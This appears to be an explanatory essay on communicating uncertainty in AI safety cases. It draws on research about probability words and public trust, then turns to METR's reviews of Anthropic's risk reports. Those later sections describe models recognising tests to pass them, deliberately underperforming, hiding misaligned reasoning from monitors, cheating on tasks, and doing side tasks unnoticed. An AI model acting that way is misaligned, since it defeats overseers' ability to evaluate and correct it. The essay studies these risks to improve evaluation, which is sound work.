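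Readers also use what they know about an event to interpret probability words. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that the base rate, or how often such events usually happen, influences their interpretation. A "slight chance" of rain in London may suggest a higher number than a "slight chance" of snow in July. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to match particular phrases to particular numbers, translate the phrases differently in different contexts.

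Patt and Schrag, cited in Budescu's 2009 paper, found that writers and readers also interpret probability words differently depending on the severity of the event. The two researchers suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the risks in the IPCC's reports. In Budescu's data, readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about extreme heat and cold than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The paper suggests that this was because "extreme" is vaguer than a measurement in metres, but concedes that severity or some other difference could be the reason. A developer can at least reduce the vagueness by defining the harm, for example as "an attack costing more than $1 billion" rather than "serious harm".

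Readers can respond differently to two phrases that convey the same probability if one is positive and the other negative. Positive phrases such as "likely" direct attention to reasons why something might happen, while negative ones such as "unlikely" direct attention to reasons why it might not. Wintle and her co-authors describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many participants endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. A board might likewise react differently to "some possibility that Model A could help an attacker" and "quite uncertain whether Model A could help an attacker".

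Readers also disagree more about negative terms than positive ones. In the intelligence experiment, the standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety cases because their main conclusions usually say that harm is unlikely.

Readers can also take "unlikely" to mean "never". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Teigen and colleagues in which people most often linked the word to outcomes that do not occur. For instance, they took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. This seems to contradict the climate studies, where readers' numbers for "unlikely" were too high. The difference may lie in the task,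 since readers in the climate studies gave a probability for the word, while people in Teigen's experiments chose an outcome that it described. A board member could say that "unlikely" means 30% and still plan as if the event will not happen.

The order of words and numbers matters in such tasks. The same guidance reports that Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People still tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the end of the range when the word came first, but their answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one when the number came first. Wintle's team put the word first, so the most successful format in its experiment might do better still with the order reversed. For Model A, that would be "0–10% (very unlikely)".

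### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening but has low confidence in that estimate. A reader should keep 70% as the central estimate and allow a wider range around it, such as 45–90% instead of 65–75%.

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. When participants saw a word for the analyst's confidence, they changed their central estimate more than the width of their range. Analysts and the public both made this mistake. When other tasks separated the questions about best estimates from those about upper and lower limits, about a quarter of the analysts and over half of the other participants also gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely".

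The experiments support the worry behind Directive 203's ban on putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, but separating them may not be enough if readers don't understand what a confidence rating means. The developer of Model A wrote that a costly attack was very unlikely and that it had "low confidence in this judgement". Some board members might read the second statement as correcting the first and conclude that an attack is fairly likely. A range would be less ambiguous. The board can see how much the engineers' disagreement matters from the two upper limits that the developer calculated for the chance of an attack, 2% and 2.6%, but not from "low confidence".

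Most members of the public in Irwin and Mandel's study preferred numbers to words, while intelligence analysts were about equally split. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. Yet *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all intelligence organisations chose standard phrases to communicate probability after the intelligence failure over Iraq.

Analysts' resistance to numbers may fade as they use them. Wintle and her co-authors describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated. Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements. His account is evidence that the practice can work, but he was promoting the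 change and had no comparison group.

Stating an estimate as a clear number doesn't make it accurate. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people tend to be overconfident in their intuitive probabilities, compared with how often they turn out to be right. A board that reads "2%" exactly as the engineers meant it will still be misled if the engineers are overconfident.

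### Whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust

A company might hesitate to publish its doubts for fear of losing readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, some participants read that an official report estimated that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group saw a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions of the text were about tigers in India or global temperatures.

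On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. Combining the four experiments gave a clearer result. The table shows each effect as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

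| How the text disclosed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range with a central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| Sentence saying only that uncertainty exists | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The style of disclosure therefore mattered a good deal. A single cautious word such as "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it did not make readers aware of any uncertainty either. The results were similar for figures on immigration, a politically divisive subject, and people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

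Van der Bles and her co-authors ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. Some had seen a rate of 3.9%, and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the other readers did.

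*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. Saying that the number was uncertain, without giving a range, lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. All these effects are small, although statements without a range had lowered trust much more in the earlier experiments.

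Kerr's team then asked 2,309 people in the UK about daily deaths, using either a current figure or a forecast for the following week. Including a range did not significantly affect trust in either case. Participants who saw a range also thought the number was just as certain as participants who saw none did. Readers may have kept their trust in the number because they took little notice of the range.

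Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. In one of the 2020 experiments, halving the width of the range around the unemployment figure for some participants and doubling it for others made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. They had nothing to compare the range with, so an author should explain what a range implies, for example by stating whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

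Readers can be reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain, as van der Bles and her co-authors point out. If Model A's test score may be misleading, the developer should want the board to rely less on that score.

Kerr and his co-authors tested only direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, and not indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. Doubt about whether Model A recognised its tests is indirect, and the developer's statement about it gave reasons and consequences. In the experiments, the sentence that lost readers' trust gave neither. It was closer to "evaluation awareness remains a limitation of current methods", the vague wording that some developers might prefer because it seems less alarming.

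### Very small probabilities

Safety cases often deal with probabilities far below any tested in these experiments, such as Buhl and colleagues' threshold of one in ten million per year. The climate studies of 2009 and 2014 did not test the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%). The lowest range in any of the experiments was 1–5%, for "almost no chance" on the intelligence scale. When Wintle's team asked 809 people what that phrase meant to them without context, their answers averaged above that range.

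The answer formats in these studies could not record very small chances, such as one in a million. Participants in the 2009 climate study moved a cursor along a line 11.5 centimetres long, on which 1% is about a millimetre. The intelligence experiment used a slider marked in whole percentages, so the smallest answer above zero was 1%. The Canadian analysts in Ho's study rated how well each phrase fitted probabilities in steps of ten percentage points.

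The measures of agreement would also miss the errors that matter most for catastrophes. Suppose a report calls an event "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" and its authors believe the chance is one in ten million, while a board member takes it to be 0.9%. The board member's answer would count as correct because it is inside the stated range, even though it is 90,000 times higher than the authors' estimate.

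The errors may still run in the same direction, since readers overestimated low probabilities both on the climate scale and at the bottom of the intelligence scale. Overestimating a risk in a safety case could make the board more cautious, but people in Teigen's experiments linked "unlikely" to things that never happen, so the same report could alarm one reader and reassure another. Wintle and her co-authors suggest that fields that regularly deal with rare events reserve some words for the most extreme chances, such as 0–1%, though that band is far too wide for a threshold of one in ten million.

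The experiments also tested words that express only probability, and they scored readers' answers against a published scale. The ratings in Anthropic's risk reports differ in both respects, because they describe expected harm and have no numerical scale.

None of these studies compared different ways of writing a tiny chance, such as "0.00001%" and "one in ten million", or tested whether the choice affects executives' decisions. A developer can run a simple check before a release decision by asking each author and board member to write down, separately, what yearly chance of catastrophe they think the report describes. Kent learned a good deal from asking his board a similar question, although the estimate had already gone out by then.

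## Explaining why evidence is trusted or discounted

A board can understand "0–10% (very unlikely)" exactly as the developer meant it and still not know why the developer believes it. Model A's score of 2 out of 40 is more reassuring the less often a dangerous model would get the same score.

### Weight of evidence

The weight of a piece of evidence is how much it should shift belief between a claim and its denial. An assessor estimates it by comparing how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio expresses the comparison as a single number:

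likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, so it multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 19. An assessor who started at 50% should now be 95% sure that the model is safe.

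The idea goes back to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. Good used the logarithm of the ratio, so that the weights of independent results add up. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about evidence this way in Assurance 2.0, and they also give a popular measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. The measure is 1 for a result that could occur only if the claim were true, 0 for an uninformative result and −1 for a result that could occur only if the claim were false. For the passed test, it is (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.90.

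Now suppose that some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, so that unsafe models pass 60% of the time. This would happen if about 58% of them recognised the test and always passed, while the rest still passed 5% of the time. The measure falls to (0.95 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. The assessor who started at 50% should now be only 61% sure that the model is safe, although the test report looks the same.

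A failed test would still be informative. A safe model fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one now fails 40%, so a failure multiplies by eight the odds that the model is unsafe. Evaluation awareness therefore undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Running more tests may not help much, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

Stating only how probable a claim is, given the evidence, can hide whether the evidence supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with another example of a test oracle, which judges a program's outputs. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system, so it seems very likely to be sound. But the requirements have changed slightly, and the old checks didn't test how the oracle handles the new ones. Without further evidence, an unsound oracle would have passed those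 checks just as easily, so the measure is zero.

In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer informal ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" to calculating the measure, because the benefit comes from asking whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. The question is useful for AI risk reports too. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly because people could easily trick it into ignoring its rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that this was barely any evidence, because how easily people can trick a model is largely unrelated to how capable it is.

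### What to say about each main item

A safety case should state what each main piece of evidence measures, how it could mislead, whether the conclusion depends on it, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

Tests often measure something narrower than their names suggest. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes an example from Anthropic's November 2026 advice to other developers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but would fail to direct anyone to help. An author should report such a score as a refusal rate, not a safety score.

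A test result can mislead for mundane reasons, such as a difference in how long participants had. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which biology experts wrote a laboratory protocol with the model's help and graders counted the critical errors. The experts made 6.6 errors on average, compared with 5.6 for a group that used the previous model, Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the other group had four, so the higher error count may not mean that the new model was less helpful for dangerous work. Anthropic mentions the time difference beside the result.

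In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to identify more clearly which evidence was load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion would change without it. Anthropic had given three reasons for thinking that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but had not said which mattered most. A critic who refuted one of the three could not tell whether the conclusion should change.

Stating in advance what would change the conclusion makes it harder to explain away a bad result. For the biology trial, Anthropic first set its limit at an average of 4.5 critical errors out of 18, and fewer errors than that would have been an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, so that only a more capable model would trigger the warning. Anthropic disclosed both limits, so a reader who finds the change suspicious can see that the result of 6.6 was on the safe side of both.

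For Model A's test report, the record could look like this, with invented figures:

> E3 measures how many of 40 hard steps in a cyberattack Model A can complete in our test environment. Model A completed two. The score could mislead if the model held back (doubt D3) or if attackers have better tools than ours. We think a score this low is 90% likely if the model cannot give serious help and 30% likely if it can. We would not release the model without this evidence. Before testing, we decided that a score above five would rule out release.

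The likelihood ratio is 3, so a board member who was initially 50% sure of C1 should now be 75% sure, on this evidence alone. The board can also challenge the 30%, for example by asking how the engineers allowed for D3.

### Why reviewers discount AI tests

Most tests of dangerous abilities cannot show that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task proves that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

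Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. A failed task is still some evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the harder the testers try, the less likely a capable model is to fail. They also accept that when the danger is human misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This could be feasible if testers have tools or versions of the model that attackers lack. For Model A, the developer could replace C4, the claim that the score reflects the model's best, with the narrower claim that attackers won't do better than its own engineers. A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

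Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a low score misleading even when the testers work hard. Developers often look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. METR argued in 2025 that Anthropic relied too much on such checks for Opus 4. Training by trial and error might teach a model to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the absence of such mentions would be weak evidence that the model didn't know it was being tested. METR thought this cast "meaningful doubt" on Anthropic's argument, though the model's limited abilities made the problem less worrying.

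A test becomes saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the company stopped using them to rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. A model that is good at short, well-defined tasks and a model that could replace a researcher would both get high scores, so a high score is barely evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

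However, Opus 4.6 exceeded limits that Anthropic had set for these tests. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where the limit for matching an entry-level researcher was 0.6. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, past the limit of 300, after engineers gave it new scaffolding that more than doubled its usual result. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". If a developer sets a limit and then discounts the test when a model exceeds it, readers need to know why the result shouldn't count as evidence of danger.

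The uncertainty from a small sample is the easiest to quantify. If Model A could solve 15% of all hacking tasks of this kind, it would still solve two or fewer of 40 randomly chosen tasks about one time in 20. Testing it on more tasks would reduce that uncertainty, but would not help if the model was deliberately underperforming on all of them.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report addressed the danger that AI could automate research and speed up technology enough to upset the global balance of power. It rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could not fully automate this research. Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it based that judgement of the model's abilities mainly on its own employees' opinions. The system card tells readers this, stating that the judgement "rests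 primarily on an internal survey".

The company asked 16 technical staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It did not decide in advance how many positive answers would change its conclusion, but said it would expect many if the model had reached that level.

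At first, eleven employees said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

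This was not quite true. For its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

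METR had more serious reasons to give the survey little weight. The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR therefore could not use the survey to distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one, however many people took part. It suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting employees write any percentage.

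METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well. Its controlled trials had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic has cited METR's research as showing that developers tend to overestimate the benefit. That bias alone would make a "no" more reassuring, because people who overrate AI would be too ready to say yes. But METR worried more specifically that employees might not know what a model they had hardly used could do with better tools, and so could either overestimate or underestimate it.

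Parts of the survey may have nudged people towards "no". They read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the level that requires stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could change a yes to a no but not the reverse. METR considered the follow-up a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. It also considered the sample size a minor issue, but if one in six employees would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

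A larger survey would not have solved the other problems. Anthropic later asked 130 employees how much a newer model, Mythos Preview, increased their output. The median answer was four times, though the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

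Even perfect answers to the survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for example if it ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because Anthropic was using AI research as an early warning for those fields.

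METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later supported the point about acceleration. After examining internal data for about eleven weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although staff mainly used the models as assistants. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the gain might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. The finding shows that a survey about replacing researchers could miss much of the effect of AI on research, although it concerns later models and so doesn't show that the February rating of Opus 4.6 was wrong.

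### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this material useful but still insufficient.

METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use. Nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated research in any dangerous field. This lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that the model could not do so, judged by its likelihood ratio. No reports would be expected if the model lacked the capability, but if it had it, someone would probably have noticed, since many people had access and good reasons to automate research.

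However, that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Public use can confirm afterwards that a release was safe, but it can't justify the decision to release. It also provides no evidence about models that a company uses only internally. METR's review did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview. For the next model, Anthropic would need better evidence before the release. METR suggested tracking how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of its research, which might reveal acceleration earlier than a staff survey.

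### The original and updated reviews

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR left two objections out of the updated version. The first was about the missing answer. The second was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report omitted that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

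With those objections gone, METR changed its verdict on how Anthropic had presented the evidence from a significant issue to no issues. METR still criticized the survey's design and still concluded that the risk was very low but that the report had not established this. Anthropic could correct its description of the survey by changing a few words, but that would not make the survey more informative.

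METR advises readers to use the original, which is sensible because the updated version assesses a document that did not yet exist. The updated version's summary includes a footnote that one employee had not directly answered the question, but it omits that Anthropic had first reported the answer as a no. An appendix describes both removed objections, so a careful reader can reconstruct what changed. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

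### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who sees only test results cannot always tell how a developer trained the model or whether the developer omitted something important. For its 2025 review of Opus 4, METR therefore gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR expected the review's conclusions to depend on. METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each assumption, and why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5.

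If an assumption on the list is false, some reassuring result becomes less informative. The table paraphrases five of these assumptions and adds the evidence each one affects.

| Assumption that METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Evidence that would be weaker if it were false |
|---|---|
| No training quietly reduced the abilities that matter for Anthropic's safety thresholds | Low scores on tests of those abilities |
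| Anthropic did not directly penalise written reasoning that mentioned scheming or deception | The absence of such reasoning |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text | Written reasoning as a record of how the model thinks |
| Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform during training, and monitoring should have caught it | Low scores on any test |
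| METR had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR's own tests |

METR also tried to check the answers by asking Anthropic to make them available to its employees and requesting interviews with employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the answers. One interview is a weak check, because a single employee may not know about a problem in another team.

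Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without changing the behaviour. Its reasoning would then be likely to show no sign of misalignment whether or not the model was misaligned. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR used the corrected answer to support its argument that Opus 4 might hide misaligned reasoning.

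The first answer looks more like a mistake than concealment, because Anthropic itself found the contrary evidence. But METR would have relied on a wrong answer if it had accepted the completed checklist without asking how the company knew. A better form would require the company to give the basis for each answer, including who checked, what records they examined and how large an effect they could have missed.

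"Negligible" is also as hard to check as "low risk". Anthropic's August 2026 report gave a number for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It estimated that their written reasoning had accidentally been used to calculate rewards in at least 2.7% of training episodes, according to Webull. The company aims to reduce this to below 0.1%. Reviewers can compare that percentage across models, but they would still need experiments to find out how much the affected episodes taught the models to omit from their reasoning.

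## How outside reviewers mark where they are unconvinced

Suppose an outside reviewer reads the safety case for Model A and calls it "broadly sound, with some concerns". The board cannot tell whether the reviewer finds the test report hard to follow, doubts that a low score shows the model lacks the ability, or suspects that Model A is dangerous. If the test report is unclear, the developer can rewrite it. If the reviewer doubts what the score shows, the developer needs a better argument or more evidence. If the reviewer suspects danger, the board might have reason to refuse the release.

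### Three judgements about one claim

In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR rated each major claim in three ways. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong its evidence was. "Agreement with claim" is METR's own view, which can draw on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

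For information and rigor, "Sufficient" means METR had no objections or only minor ones. "Non-critical" means it had at least one significant objection, but none that significantly affected the report's key conclusion. "Critical" means an objection was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. No claim received this rating. The table shows five of the 16 claims METR rated.

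| Anthropic's claim (paraphrased) | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
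| Claim 3: Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 adds little risk by poisoning future models' training data | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

METR agreed with the claim about poisoned training data even though Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of such an attack. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might conceivably manage this kind of sabotage if there were none. Anthropic could answer that objection by publishing the reasoning behind its judgement. For Claim 2, Anthropic had presented its evidence well enough, but METR did not accept all of the reasoning.

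The agreement rating is the hardest to interpret. METR defines it as whether a claim is "strongly supported by evidence in this report or from other sources", so a reviewer could think a claim is probably true and still withhold full agreement. METR doesn't define "mostly agree", but for Claim 2 it seems to mean that METR accepted the claim for complex tasks but thought the model might be able to hide simpler reasoning.

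### Grading the objections

METR also graded each objection by how much it mattered. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect the key conclusion.

METR raised a minor issue with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, such as a system that makes 1,000 attempts and takes a vote. It called the issue minor because such scaffolding is impractical and a model would probably need to be far more capable than that to pose a sabotage risk.

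The summary tables do not show this kind of disagreement. METR rated both the information and the reasoning for Claim 1 "Sufficient", although it listed four minor issues with that claim, including this one.

A less obvious drawback of grading an objection by its effect on the conclusion is that the grade depends on what else the reviewer believes. If a reviewer has good outside evidence that a model is safe, even a worthless argument for its safety might not contain a critical issue, because the reviewer would still accept the conclusion. METR was close to this position in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research but agreed with that conclusion.

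Each grade also applies to only one objection. Several significant issues could together undermine a conclusion that none of them would undermine alone, so a reviewer should also judge their combined effect. METR did this for one claim in its next review of Anthropic's sabotage reports, adding a separate issue to say that the evidence as a whole did not convincingly support the claim.

### Reasoning that a model need not write out

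For many issues, METR quotes the passage it disputes, gives its objection and explains how much the objection matters, as it did for its main disagreement in October 2025.

Anthropic had considered whether Opus 4 might only be pretending to be bad at hiding its reasoning. If so, the model would need a strategy for concealing its motives, and Anthropic wrote that this strategy "would have to be devised without using extended thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for a model that was unreliable at complex tasks.

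METR replied that concealment might not require a strategy. A model might leave its misaligned goals out of its written reasoning by intuition, or it might learn to do so in training. METR thought this especially plausible for Opus 4 because training had put some pressure on its written reasoning, as Anthropic had acknowledged in its answers to the assurance checklist.

The objection also weakened any part of Anthropic's argument that relied on monitoring the model's reasoning, and it was one reason METR doubted that Opus 4 would reveal in writing that it had recognised a test. METR listed that doubt as a separate significant issue and rated both Claim 2 and Claim 3 "mostly agree".

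METR's confidence in the overall conclusion fell only "slightly". It still thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be hiding misaligned reasoning in this way, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

A reader can follow each of these steps and decide where to disagree. Someone who accepts the objection might reasonably lose more than a little confidence, since Claim 2, Claim 3 and the monitoring all depend partly on the model's written reasoning. METR's grounds for reassurance also weaken as models improve. In March 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for having no direct measurements of how well Opus 4.6 could reason without writing its steps down when testers tried hard to elicit that ability. It recommended training a model to hide misaligned reasoning to find out.

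### Issues that disappear between drafts

METR notes in a footnote that an earlier draft of its October 2025 review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version has nine minor and three significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had addressed many of its points. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

This is partly a sign that the review worked. If Anthropic rewrote an unclear sentence, few readers need to see the complaint about the old one. Anthropic might instead have answered an objection with new data, which would strengthen the argument, or deleted the claim that METR had challenged, which could leave a gap. The counts don't show which of these happened, or whether METR withdrew some objections because it had been wrong.

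Publishing the missing issues would also help readers judge the parts of the report that METR examined less closely. If outsiders found 23 problems in a draft, similar problems probably remain where nobody looked as hard. But a company might be reluctant to share early drafts if reviewers published every mistake in them, and a long list of resolved objections could distract readers from the open ones.

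In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. The first review (METR, 2026) assesses the report as it stood on 11 February, and the updated review (METR, 2026) assesses a revision from 3 March. The first review lists eight significant and 15 minor issues. METR removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones in the update, and an appendix reproduces all of the removed issues. METR (2026) recommends that people read the review of the February version.

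METR also introduced a label, "Issue resolved by private correspondence", for objections it dropped because Anthropic told it something not in the report. One objection concerned a test of whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to go unnoticed in testing, but still at least once in wide use. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in the results because the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, and it left out the score. METR asked for the score, and marked the issue as resolved after Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. Anthropic later added information to the March version of its report, and METR removed the issue.

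In another case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR kept the point as a minor issue and explained both effects, whereas marking it only as "resolved" would have left out the second.

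The appendix still does not explain why METR was satisfied with each change. In February, METR objected that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as the main possible source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and raised its ratings for the claim that Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce such goals, from "Significant issue(s)" and "Mostly agree" to "Sufficient" and "Agree". With a sentence on what Anthropic had changed, readers could tell whether METR had seen new evidence about the model or only a better argument.

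### An uncertain claim under an accepted conclusion

The label "Significant issue(s)" replaced "Non-critical" in the March reviews. The new label is better because "non-critical" can sound like "nothing to worry about". METR also rated Claim 3 "Uncertain", a rating it had not used in October 2025. Claim 3 is that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from Anthropic's alignment assessment.

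METR had several reasons for doubting this claim. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It also listed examples of clear misbehaviour, and inferred that the assessment might have missed other problems of similar or greater severity. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it had used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models.
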